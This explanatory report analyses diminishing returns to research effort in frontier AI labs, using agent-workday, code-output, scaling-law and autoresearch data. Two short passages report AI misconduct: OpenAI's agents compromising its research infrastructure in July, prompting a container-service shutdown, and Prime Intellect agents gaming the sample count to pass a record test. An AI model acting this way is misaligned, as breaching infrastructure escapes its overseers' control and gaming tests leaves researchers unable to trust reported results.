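# Diminishing returns to research effort in frontier AI development

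## How research effort becomes a better model

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI systems, called frontier models. They improve their models in two ways: by buying more computing hardware and by making software progress, which means finding better algorithms, data and training methods that produce a better model on the same hardware. Research effort is everything a company puts into finding improvements, including the work of its staff, the computing power for trying out ideas, and the work of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves over many steps, writing code and running experiments. Returns to research effort diminish when each additional unit yields less improvement than the one before. The gain from the next unit, which economists call the marginal return, can be small even when the average return over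 all past effort is large.

Research effort grew very fast during 2026. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were running 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every day of human work, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. Anthropic reports an eightfold rise in merged code, but METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, considers that figure difficult to translate into research productivity. OpenAI likewise expects its overall progress to lag behind its counts of code and experiments, though it says agents are meaningfully speeding up research. These are judgements, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a direct measurement of its overall pace.

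Later figures make the gap look wider. Agent work per OpenAI researcher rose elevenfold, from 0.5 to 5.7 agent-workdays a day, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Since August 2025 OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines the results of many benchmarks. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, puts the rise of the best models at 14 points a year since September 2024. So the pace is perhaps a sixth faster, with eleven times the agent labour. The comparison is loose because the two series differ in method and dates, an agent's workday is not equivalent to a researcher's, and much of the extra agent work came after June, too late to show fully in the models of that autumn. It is also unclear how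 much improvement one point on the index represents.

### From an idea to the main training run

OpenAI describes model research as a chain of steps for getting an improvement into one of its core models. A researcher first designs a change, such as a new way of mixing the training data. The team then writes evaluations, which test whether the change makes a model better, and builds the infrastructure, the software for running the change on a large number of chips. Next, the team tests the change at scale, because a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. During these runs, staff look for faults, including ordinary bugs and unsafe behaviour by the model. If the change passes, it goes into the main training run with the other changes the company has accepted.

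A change improves the model only if it passes all of these steps, so a failure at one holds up the rest. If agents let a team write fifty candidate changes a week, but the team has the computing power to test only five, it can adopt at most five and the rest wait. If an evaluation is bad, the team can't tell good changes from useless ones and may spend weeks scaling up the wrong candidate. A bug in the infrastructure can make a good idea look worthless, causing the team to drop it.

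Agents help more with some steps than with others. iXBT reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs and 72% of tasks answering technical questions, but only 29% of tasks building the environments in which models are trained and tested, and 25% of tasks involving code that serves models to users. OpenAI cautions that these rates may partly reflect changes in which tasks its staff delegated as the agents improved. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what agents wrote in OpenAI's September data, and over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI concludes that the tasks that are hardest to automate will fill more of its researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks, with compute a further constraint.

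OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 shows how a fault in one place can stop work elsewhere. On July 20, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the container service, which provided the sealed software environments it used for training. It later restored the service under much tighter restrictions. Compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. On August 7, early evidence that the new model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities led to more restrictions, and in the following week the allocation of chips to Astra-class work fell by a further 59.2%. OpenAI also reports that the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, enough to offset about 85% of that fall. Total chip use that week would therefore have shown little sign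 of the interruption to work on the most advanced model.

### Three effects under one name

People use "diminishing returns" to describe three different effects in AI development, which are easy to confuse because all three can occur at the same company at the same time.

Returns to compute diminish within a single training run. If a company keeps its methods fixed and trains with more compute, the model makes fewer errors, but each doubling of compute reduces error by less than the one before. This happens even without any research.

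Returns also diminish when a company has more researchers working at the same time. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe two problems in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*: additional researchers may duplicate each other's efforts, and some of the most valuable research is hard to split into parallel parts. Two teams may unknowingly try the same idea, or one team may be unable to start until another has finished. A company that cut its staff would avoid much of this waste.

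Finally, improvements can get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Neither good coordination nor a smaller team solves this problem, because the easy discoveries are already in use. Chan and colleagues point to computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where maintaining the same rate of progress has taken substantially more research labour over time.

Returns to research effort diminish because some effort is duplicated or spent waiting, and because the easy ideas run out. The flattening curve of a single training run is relevant mainly as a way to measure the size of an improvement. The two causes of diminishing returns are hard to separate in practice because a growing lab usually adds researchers and uses up ideas at the same time. To separate them, one would want to compare different amounts of effort at the same state of knowledge, but a single lab's history rarely allows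 that comparison.

### The standard equation

Economists who study innovation have an equation that gives each effect its own parameter. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI in this form:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

A is the quality of the lab's software, t is time, and dA/dt is the rate at which quality rises. E is effective research labour, human and automated, in which a day of agent work counts for as much as it accomplishes. The duplication parameter λ (lambda) determines how much progress speeds up when effort at a given moment increases. The difficulty parameter β (beta) determines how quickly further improvements become harder to find as past ones accumulate. For simplicity, this version leaves out limits from compute and data.

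Dividing both sides by A makes the equation easier to read:

(dA/dt)/A = E^λ / A^β

The left side is now the growth rate of software quality, for example in per cent a year. More effort raises this rate by increasing the numerator, and past success lowers it by increasing the denominator.

If λ were 0.5, to pick an illustrative value, a lab that doubled its research labour overnight would multiply its growth rate by 2^0.5, or about 1.41, making progress 41% faster. With λ at 1, the growth rate would double. Chan and colleagues average published estimates of λ for three areas of AI research and get 1.40, which would mean that doubling the labour multiplies the pace by about 2.6. However, those estimates measure labour by the number of people who publish papers in an area, and Chan and colleagues warn that such proxies can make the results too high or too low.

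If β is 1 and labour stays constant, the growth rate halves each time software quality doubles. A lab that was improving its software at 60% a year would slow to 30% after one doubling. To get back to 60%, it would need twice the labour if λ is 1, or four times the labour if λ is 0.5. If β were 0, the lab would keep improving at 60% a year with the same labour, however much it had already discovered.

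The returns to research effort, r, are λ divided by β. This ratio follows from the growth-rate equation, in which progress can hold a steady rate only if E^λ and A^β grow in proportion, so that A grows in proportion to E^(λ/β). In the long run, if effort grows steadily, r is therefore the number of doublings of software quality that each doubling of cumulative effort produces. If λ is 0.5 and β is 1, r is 0.5, and the lab has to double its effort twice to double the quality of its software once. Effort can therefore grow quickly while progress stays steady, and this pattern doesn't show that research has stalled.

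The value of r also depends on what counts as effort. Chan and colleagues count only labour, because they want to know what would happen if AI systems took over the research while the stock of chips stayed roughly constant. Economists who measure research in dollars include equipment as well as people. Because r is lower for labour alone than for all inputs together, anyone comparing estimates has to check which inputs each one includes.

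### Why the yardstick matters

The equation does not specify what A measures. Chan and colleagues distinguish efficiency improvements, which let a new system match an old one using less compute or data, from capability improvements, which let it do things no earlier system could do, or do things better. They acknowledge that it is currently unclear how to combine the two in a single number. The existing estimates of r for AI research use training efficiency, which doubles when a developer needs half as much compute to train a model to a fixed level of performance.

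The flattening curve of a training run shows how much rides on this choice. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, writes the usual scaling law in a form equivalent to this:

L = L₀ + K·C^(−κ)

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, C is the compute used in the training run, and K is a constant. L₀ is a floor that more compute cannot lower, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest of the loss, L − L₀, is the reducible error, and the exponent κ (kappa) determines how fast it falls as compute grows. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues reported a κ of about 0.05 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), the paper that made such curves a standard tool. Later fits differ, but 0.05 is close enough for illustration.

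A method that doubles training efficiency lets the same chips do the work of twice as many, which has the same effect on the loss as doubling C. With an exponent of 0.05, the reducible error is multiplied by 2^(−0.05), so it falls by about 3.4%. With the exponent of 0.063 that Lu uses in his example, it falls by about 4.3%. Halving the reducible error at an exponent of 0.05 would take twenty doublings of efficiency, or roughly a millionfold gain.

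Chan and colleagues cite estimates that software improvements alone double training efficiency about every 4.5 months, or slightly more than a sixfold gain in a year. At an exponent of 0.05, the same year of research lowers the reducible error by about 9%, so a company could honestly report either a sixfold gain in efficiency or a 9% reduction in error.

The choice of what A measures also affects r. Suppose that r is 1 when A stands for training efficiency, so that each doubling of effort doubles efficiency. If A stands for the inverse of the reducible error instead, the same research record gives an r of 0.05. The duplication parameter λ stays the same, since doubling the labour speeds up progress by the same factor on either scale, but β becomes twenty times larger. Ideas then seem to be getting harder to find much more quickly, although the researchers have made the same discoveries.

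A small fall in error can matter a great deal to users. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the log-perplexity of the company's models, another name for this kind of loss. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make productive use of written step-by-step reasoning. Pachocki reports transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics at values below 0.8.

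Loss also has weaknesses as a measure, and Pachocki acknowledges several of them, according to Mint's *Explained*. Step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its log-perplexity. The loss floor is also unknown, and its value greatly affects any conversion of loss into efficiency. With an exponent of 0.05, the fall from 0.99 to 0.91 would correspond to about 5 times the compute if the floor were 0, and about 35 times if it were 0.5.

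The most surprising recent evidence is hard to interpret because it measures pretraining loss, which falls with both software progress and larger training runs. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one bend to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times faster. This acceleration appears to be the opposite of diminishing returns. OpenAI attributes it mainly to long-term investment in research and compute and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

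In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but doubts it. He also notes that the loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and post-training. The Epoch index, by contrast, rose by 14 points a year from September 2024 to the end of that period. In 2026 the loss began to fall seven times faster, while the index kept rising at close to its old rate.

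## What more code adds to research output

Code is the easiest part of research effort for an AI company to count. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per person per day into the codebase the whole company shares in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The amount per person was flat until the end of 2024, began to rise in 2025, when Anthropic's model Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as newer models worked by themselves for longer. The eightfold figure compares means, so a minority of very prolific staff could account for much of the increase.

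By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code, up from a few per cent before February 2025. That share is a poor measure of how much more the staff achieve. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) examined the work of 160,000 programmers and estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States but had raised quarterly code output by only 3.6%.

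Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the company's newest model, Mythos Preview, as they would have without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, and it calls the eightfold rise in code "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Self-estimates can be unreliable. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced open-source developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

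### From code to researcher uplift

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate the researcher uplift implied by an eightfold increase in code. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI tools raise what one researcher produces when compute stays fixed. Kwa presents the result as his opinion and notes that some of his colleagues disagree. By his definition, an uplift of 2 is as useful as having every researcher do everything twice as fast. Hiring twice as many researchers would usually help less, because of duplication and waiting.

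Kwa begins with the Cobb-Douglas function, the simplest formula economists use for something that takes more than one input to produce. Written in terms of changes since before AI tools, it is:

U = M^s × N^(1−s)

U is researcher uplift. M is the factor by which a researcher's code output has risen, and N is the same factor for everything else a researcher does, such as thinking, writing and discussing results. The coding share s is the fraction of working time spent on code before AI. If AI helps only with code, N stays at 1 and the formula reduces to U = M^s. For a researcher who spent half their working time on code before AI and now produces eight times as much of it, uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

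This formula has diminishing returns. If a researcher's output before AI is 1, doubling the original amount of code adds 0.41 to it. Going from eight to nine times the original amount adds only 0.17, although the amount of extra code is the same.

The result depends heavily on s. Kwa uses 0.5 because it is roughly the median of what people told him was reasonable, but he says he is substantially uncertain about it. Eight times the code would give an uplift of 2 if coding took a third of a researcher's time, and 4 if it took two thirds.

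The formula also gives a rough check on Anthropic's survey. In the first quarter of 2026, when the company ran the survey, code per person was 5.8 times the old level, which implies an uplift of 2.4. For the uplift to reach 4, the median answer, AI would also have had to multiply the researchers' other work by about 2.8. That seems high, since Anthropic reports that Claude still falls well short of people in choosing which goals to pursue.

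### When code can or cannot replace other work

The Cobb-Douglas function fixes the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 1. Kwa therefore repeats the calculation with a more general function, whose name, CES, stands for constant elasticity of substitution:

U = [s × M^ρ + (1−s) × N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

When σ is below 1, code and other work are complements, so extra code adds little without more of the other work. They are substitutes when σ is above 1, and plenty of code can then make up for a shortage of other work. As σ approaches 1, the formula approaches the Cobb-Douglas form.

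The choice of σ hardly changes the answer, because researchers can shift their time between coding and other work. Suppose σ is 0.5. Once AI makes coding fast, other work limits output, so researchers cut coding from 50% of their time to 17%. To produce eight times as much code in a third of the hours, they must code about 23 times as fast. The freed hours raise their other work by a factor of 1.66, and putting 8 and 1.66 into the formula gives an uplift of 2.75.

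Now suppose σ is 2. Code can replace much of the other work, so researchers spend 83% of their time on it. Eight times the code then requires them to code only 4.8 times as fast, and their other work falls to about a third of its old level. The uplift is 2.91. Kwa's results for several values of σ, all with s at 0.5, are:

| σ | Code per hour, compared with before AI | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
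|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1.0 | 8.0 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2.0 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3.0 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The estimate is stable partly because the amount of code people choose to write already reflects how useful they find it, which coding speed does not. If one knew only that researchers coded eight times as fast, the uplift could be anywhere from 2.2 (σ = 0.5) to 4.5 (σ = 2).

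The rest is a coincidence. Close to σ = 1, the gap between the true uplift and M^s follows this approximation:

ln U − s × ln M ≈ s(1−s) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ−1)

The square bracket is zero when M is e², about 7.4, and Anthropic's figure of 8 happens to be close to that. The calculation will become less robust to the choice of σ if code output keeps growing. At 20 times the old level, values of σ between 0.5 and 2 would give uplifts from about 3.4 to 6.0.

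The eightfold rise also rules out the most pessimistic case, σ = 0, in which code is useful only in fixed proportion to other work. Even if coding were instant, researchers could at most double their other work by spending all their time on it, so they would have no reason to produce more than twice as much code. Kwa considers any σ below 0.5 implausible, because it would mean that Anthropic's staff code more than 23 times as fast and spend less than 17% of their time on it.

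The calculation so far treats all code alike. AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, so Kwa also tries a version in which the high-stakes speed-up is only the cube root of the low-stakes one. If half of coding time previously went into low-stakes code, producing eight times as much code in total requires a speed-up of 22.6 for low-stakes code and 2.8 for high-stakes code, and the uplift is 2.49. Lowering the low-stakes share from 90% to 30% raises the uplift from 2.33 to 2.66. In the 90% case, the eightfold output is worth about 5.4 times as much as the original output, because most of the added code is the less valuable, low-stakes kind.

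### Whether the new lines are worth as much as the old

All of these results assume that a line of code in 2026 does as much as a line did before AI. Kwa gives three plausible reasons why it might not.

Code written with AI may take more lines to do the same job. In METR's trial, ten developers completed some tasks with AI and some without, and they wrote about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). Kwa calls the central figure sketchy, but if it held at Anthropic, the increase in code after adjusting for the extra lines would be about 4.4 times. The version with low- and high-stakes code then gives an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08.

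Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than a factor of two. Anthropic's code per person was 2.5 times the old level by the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, and rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times in the next two quarters. For wordiness to explain that later rise, the newest models would have to be much wordier than the ones just before them, which doesn't match what he has heard from users. He concedes that people who no longer have time to read the code may let it bloat.

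Researchers may also be producing code that is barely useful. Kwa has seen colleagues at METR build a visualiser for the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. Nobody would have written this code by hand. Anthropic describes a similar case from April 2026, when Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The supervising engineer thought this would have taken a person four years. The fixes were real improvements, but before AI nobody had considered them worth four years of an engineer's time, so it would be wrong to count them as a gain of four years.

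Such code has a minimum value if people spend their time sensibly. Someone who spends an hour on a task with AI presumably expects at least an hour's worth of value from it. If the task would have taken 25 hours by hand, each of those hours is worth at least 4% of an ordinary working hour. Kwa's colleagues mostly get speed-ups below 25x on such tasks, so he estimates that the resulting code is worth at least 4% as much as normal code.

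That argument fails if people write code because they enjoy it, which is Kwa's third worry. His method assumes that researchers divide their time to make the most research progress. If coding with agents is more fun than thinking about a confusing result, they will write more code, but the increase won't be evidence that the code is valuable. Unlike wordiness, this problem may grow as the tools improve.

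Nate Rush, a colleague who commented on a draft, gives these objections more weight. He suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value, which would leave about 2.5 times as much useful code. The simple formula then gives an uplift of 1.6. Rush still finds an uplift of 2 plausible, but he doesn't think a single measure can establish it.

Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, and he expects more if AI also helps with other work. These figures make an uplift above 2 plausible but don't rule out 1.6. Data on how Anthropic's researchers divide their time would narrow the range, because the same eightfold rise could come from people who now spend 17% of their time on code or 83%. These numbers don't measure the whole company's speed-up, which also depends on compute, so they don't conflict with Anthropic's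 statement in April 2026 that AI had not yet brought a sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

### A software company that set out to double its output

Studies outside the labs have followed code further, through review and release. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineering productivity within a year. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before anyone merges it. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

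Pull requests per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Much else changed in those months, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI use multiplied output by 1.46. Developers gained only about 12% when they first adopted the tools, and the gain then grew with use.

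The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two stricter methods compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI. They estimate average gains of 14% and 18%, though the 18% estimate is not statistically significant. He et al. think these methods understate the gain because they attribute the steep company-wide rise in early 2026 to the time period rather than to AI.

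The developers don't appear to have gamed the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, while the number of files in each stayed the same. Each change may have done more, or AI may have used more lines to do the same work. Bug fixes grew faster than new features, and He and colleagues can't tell how many of the fixes repaired faults in the new AI-written code.

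Spending shows diminishing returns more directly. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly bill for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. AI use rose somewhat less than the bill suggests, because some developers were switching from another tool that the figures exclude, but the cost of each additional pull request was clearly rising.

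Human review did not keep pace with the growth in code. The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while automated reviewers took over much of the checking. The rate at which developers reversed earlier changes stayed flat, which suggests that quality did not suddenly collapse. That rate would not reveal slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain.

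Anthropic also reports that human review became a new bottleneck as the amount of code grew, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. The software company's overall figure probably transfers less well to AI labs. He and colleagues regard it as an upper bound for ordinary firms, because the company did not limit AI spending and had many new projects. AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. A lab may be an even more favourable setting, because it has unlimited access to the best models and writes a good deal of new experimental code.

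### From lines of code to finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured the gain from AI tools at every stage of making software. They used records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main platform for hosting code, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who was similarly active in the same week a year earlier. They used the previous year to avoid comparing adopters with developers whose AI use wasn't recorded.

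They distinguish three kinds of tool. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types, interactive agents edit code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents finish a task without supervision. The table shows the changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The last column adds up the separately estimated effects of all three.

| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | All tools, compared with before AI |
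|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks as the output gets closer to finished software. Wordy code can't explain the whole pattern, since it adds lines but doesn't directly affect the number of commits or releases. The gains also don't seem to be simply a result of people adopting new tools when they are about to be busy. Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on a paid GitHub subscription without AI features and found no lasting effect on commits. For Docker, a programming tool that may itself be useful, they found a lasting rise of 23%, far below the 109% for interactive agents.

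They explain the shrinking gains by fitting a CES function to each stage, with the previous stage's output and human effort as inputs. The autocomplete results match an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.25, so neither input easily replaces the other. With their fitted values, if AI only wrote code, even an unlimited supply of it would raise output at the next stage by at most about 59%. Interactive agents have already exceeded that limit, raising the number of files changed by 187%, because they also help with later stages. The limit therefore changes as agents take over more of the process.

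This σ is well below 0.5, which Kwa considers the lowest plausible value for Anthropic. The two numbers measure different things, since Kwa's is for the trade-off between coding and the rest of a researcher's job. But the GitHub results make his starting point look less secure. With s at 0.5, the simple formula gives an uplift of 4.2 for the 17.3-fold rise in lines and 1.7 for the 2.8-fold rise in commits. Anthropic has published only the rise in lines, the measure that grew most on GitHub.

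Demirer and colleagues then looked at how many apps were released and how much people used them. The number of new apps in Apple's store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 a month by April 2026. But total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not rise in the Apple, Google or Chrome stores. The share of new apps in Apple's store with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The additional apps may be poor, or people may take longer than three months to find them.

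We can infer little about AI labs from the flat usage, because a lab can adopt a better training method without waiting for customers to discover it. The small rise in releases is more relevant, but the comparison is still loose. Most of the developers in the sample worked on public code only part of the time, and interactive agents raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter but by 62% in the most active. The most active quarter probably resembles a lab's full-time staff more closely. On the other hand, these developers adopted their tools in 2022 and 2025. The effect of Claude Code grew sharply after a stronger model came out in November 2025, and Anthropic's staff had even better models by the time they were producing eight times as much code.

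Software teams and AI researchers differ most in why they write code. A software team has usually decided it wants a feature before writing it, so working code achieves most of what the team set out to do. A researcher at an AI lab often writes code to find out whether an idea improves the model, and working code may show that the idea doesn't help.

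## Why many more experiments can yield small gains

Most ideas for improving a model fail when tested. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who now works independently, gave an AI agent the code for training a small language model and let it search for improvements on its own for two days. The agent repeatedly edited the code, trained the model for a fixed time, and kept the edit if the score improved, a method Karpathy named autoresearch. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. When Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger model, training took 11% less time.

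The model comes from Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), a project with a public leaderboard for how quickly eight H100 chips can train a model that outscores OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019). The agent's changes lowered the record from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, according to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026). The agent ran 700 experiments and kept 20 changes, or one for every 35 experiments. Each kept change cut training time by just under 0.6% on average, which works out to about 0.016% per experiment.

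Most of the changes adjusted existing parts of the code, including the scaling of attention (which relates each word to earlier ones), the model's initial weights, and several settings of the optimiser (which updates the weights during training). Karpathy had already tuned this model carefully, so the agent found improvements that a skilled person had missed.

People had found bigger individual improvements, though. Earlier on the *nanochat* leaderboard, a larger batch size cut the record time by 5%, and a switch to a different dataset cut it by 27%, from 2.76 to 2.02 hours. The dataset switch reduced the time by more than twice as much as the agent's 20 changes together. This comparison favors people, because the leaderboard omits their failed attempts and the agent was adjusting the training code rather than choosing data.

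Autoresearch also produced the next entry, which cut the record another 8% to 1.65 hours by 14 March, according to RepoPilot, a site that automatically summarises code projects. The leaderboard doesn't show how many experiments the agent needed, so we can't tell from it whether the return per experiment had fallen by then.

### The best of many tries

The value of extra experiments depends on what a lab does with the results. Sometimes it can use only one of the ideas it tests, for example when it compares rival designs for the same part of a model. Each idea's effect is then like a random draw from a distribution, and the lab keeps the highest draw. The table shows the best idea's expected effect for three shapes of distribution.

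| Ideas tested | Normal: standard deviations above the mean | Exponential: multiples of the average idea | Pareto (α = 3): multiples of the average idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 7.5 | 9.0 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 9.8 | 19.4 |

If the quality of ideas follows a normal, bell-shaped distribution, the gains shrink quickly. Going from 10 experiments to 100 takes 90 more experiments and improves the best idea by 0.97 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ideas differ in quality). Going from 1,000 to 10,000 takes 9,000 more experiments and improves the best idea by only 0.61 standard deviations.

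The best of N draws is usually close to the value that one draw in N exceeds. In a normal distribution, about one draw in 44 is more than two standard deviations above the mean, one in 741 is more than three, and one in 32,000 is more than four. Raising the best result by another standard deviation therefore requires multiplying the number of draws by a larger factor each time.

If the effects of the 700 changes Karpathy reported had followed a normal distribution, with one in 35 helping and the helpful ones cutting training time by an average of just under 0.6%, the best change would have cut it by about 1.8%. With ten times as many experiments, the best change would have cut it by about 2.8%.

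With an exponential tail, good ideas thin out more slowly, and each tenfold increase in tries raises the best result by the same amount, 2.3 times the value of the average idea. With a Pareto tail, rare ideas are far better than the rest. The chance that an idea's value exceeds x is proportional to x^(−α), so exceptional ideas are more common when α is smaller. Each tenfold increase in tries multiplies the best result by about 10^(1/α), or 2.15 when α is 3.

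Economists have used the same mathematics to study growth. Jones (2022) explains in *Recipes and Economic Growth* that in 1997 Samuel Kortum modelled new technologies as draws from a probability distribution and argued that steady growth required a Pareto distribution. Whatever the distribution, the thousandth draw has a one in 1,000 chance of beating the 999 before it, because each of the thousand is equally likely to be the best. New records therefore become rarer over time unless the number of draws per year keeps growing. Only a Pareto tail makes each record improve on the last by a constant percentage on average.

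With a Pareto tail, the quality of the best idea so far grows in proportion to N^(1/α), where N is the total number of experiments. Each doubling of experiments then produces 1/α doublings of quality, so r, the returns to research effort, is 1/α, or a third when α is 3. With a normal or exponential tail, r keeps falling as experiments accumulate, so a lab would need ever faster growth in experiments to keep improving at the same percentage rate.

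Jones shows that steady growth is possible without a Pareto tail if the number of draws grows fast enough. New ideas are often combinations of old ones, and each new ingredient doubles the number of possible combinations. Ten ingredients allow about a thousand combinations, and twenty allow about a million. With an exponential tail, each added ingredient improves the best combination by a constant amount, so quality can grow exponentially if the number of ingredients does.

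This is encouraging for AI research only if someone can find the good combinations without trying them all. The 20 changes the agent kept can be switched on or off in 1,048,576 ways. A quick *nanochat* test takes roughly five minutes, so one machine would need about ten years to test every combination.

No one has measured the tail of the distribution of gains from AI ideas. On the *nanochat* leaderboard, one change of dataset outweighed twenty smaller changes, which looks more like a Pareto distribution than a normal one, but the leaderboard has too few entries to fit a curve. The distribution may also depend on where a lab looks for ideas. Adjusting the settings of a program that is already tuned may offer many small gains and no large ones. More experiments of that kind would then help little, even if much better ideas existed elsewhere.

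### Adding small gains together

The autoresearch agent was not limited to one winner. It kept each improvement and built the next on top of it, and gu-log reports that the gains added up. When gains stack in this way, training time after n experiments is:

T = T₀ × (1 − g)^(n×h)

T₀ is the starting time, h is the hit rate (the share of experiments that produce a change worth keeping), and g is the average fraction by which each kept change cuts the time. If h and g stay constant, each additional experiment cuts the remaining time by the same percentage on average. Seven thousand experiments would then produce 200 kept changes and reduce the time from 2.02 hours to 38 minutes, a cut of about 69%, compared with 2.8% from keeping only the best change.

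In practice h and g fall. The agent may run out of helpful changes to the same piece of code, and gains can overlap because two changes fix the same weakness. For example, if a model learns too slowly at the start of training, a researcher can raise the early learning rate or choose better initial weights, but making either change reduces the gain from the other. Even mild overlap can limit the total gain to a small amount. If the first change yields a 1% gain and each later one yields a tenth less than the one before, 20 changes add up to about 8.8%, and 200 add up to 10%.

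Overlap can also make old changes harmful. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (Prime Intellect, 2026) describes agents searching for ways to train a small model to a target loss in fewer steps. After about 10,000 runs, the best recipe needed 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human baseline. The agents tended to keep adding components and rarely checked whether the older ones still helped. When the company had its best agent remove components one at a time and retune some settings, the recipe improved by about 20 steps, a third of its lead over the baseline. Such pruning took only about 5% of all runs.

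Some changes reinforce each other instead. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a larger experiment from August 2026, with 153 runs across 18 models. Anthropic's Fable 5, the most successful model, began testing pairs of changes once it could no longer find gains from single ones. Some pairs improved the recipe even though each change alone made it worse. An agent that tests one change at a time and discards every failure would never find these pairs. But 20 changes form 190 pairs, so searching for them takes many more experiments than testing each change alone.

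### When the best-looking result is partly luck

Training the same model twice with different random seeds gives slightly different results, because the seed determines details such as the model's initial weights. A change can therefore look helpful by chance, and this happens more often the more tests researchers run.

Suppose 20 out of 700 changes help, and a lab's test for keeping a change has a 5% chance of passing a useless one by luck. About 34 of the 680 useless changes will pass, so even if all 20 good ones pass too, most of the changes the lab keeps are useless. The whole bundle may still work, since useless changes do little harm. The gain on Karpathy's larger model therefore confirms that his 20 changes help as a group, but not that each one does.

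Prime Intellect used a much stricter test in its August experiment. To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times on fixed seeds, and the average loss had to beat 3.27859 instead of the actual target of 3.28. The extra margin reduced the chance of passing by luck to about one in a thousand. The company fixed the seeds because agents in earlier runs had gamed the number of samples to pass. If a useless change has a 5% chance of passing a test, an agent that can repeat the test ten times has a 40% chance of passing at least once.

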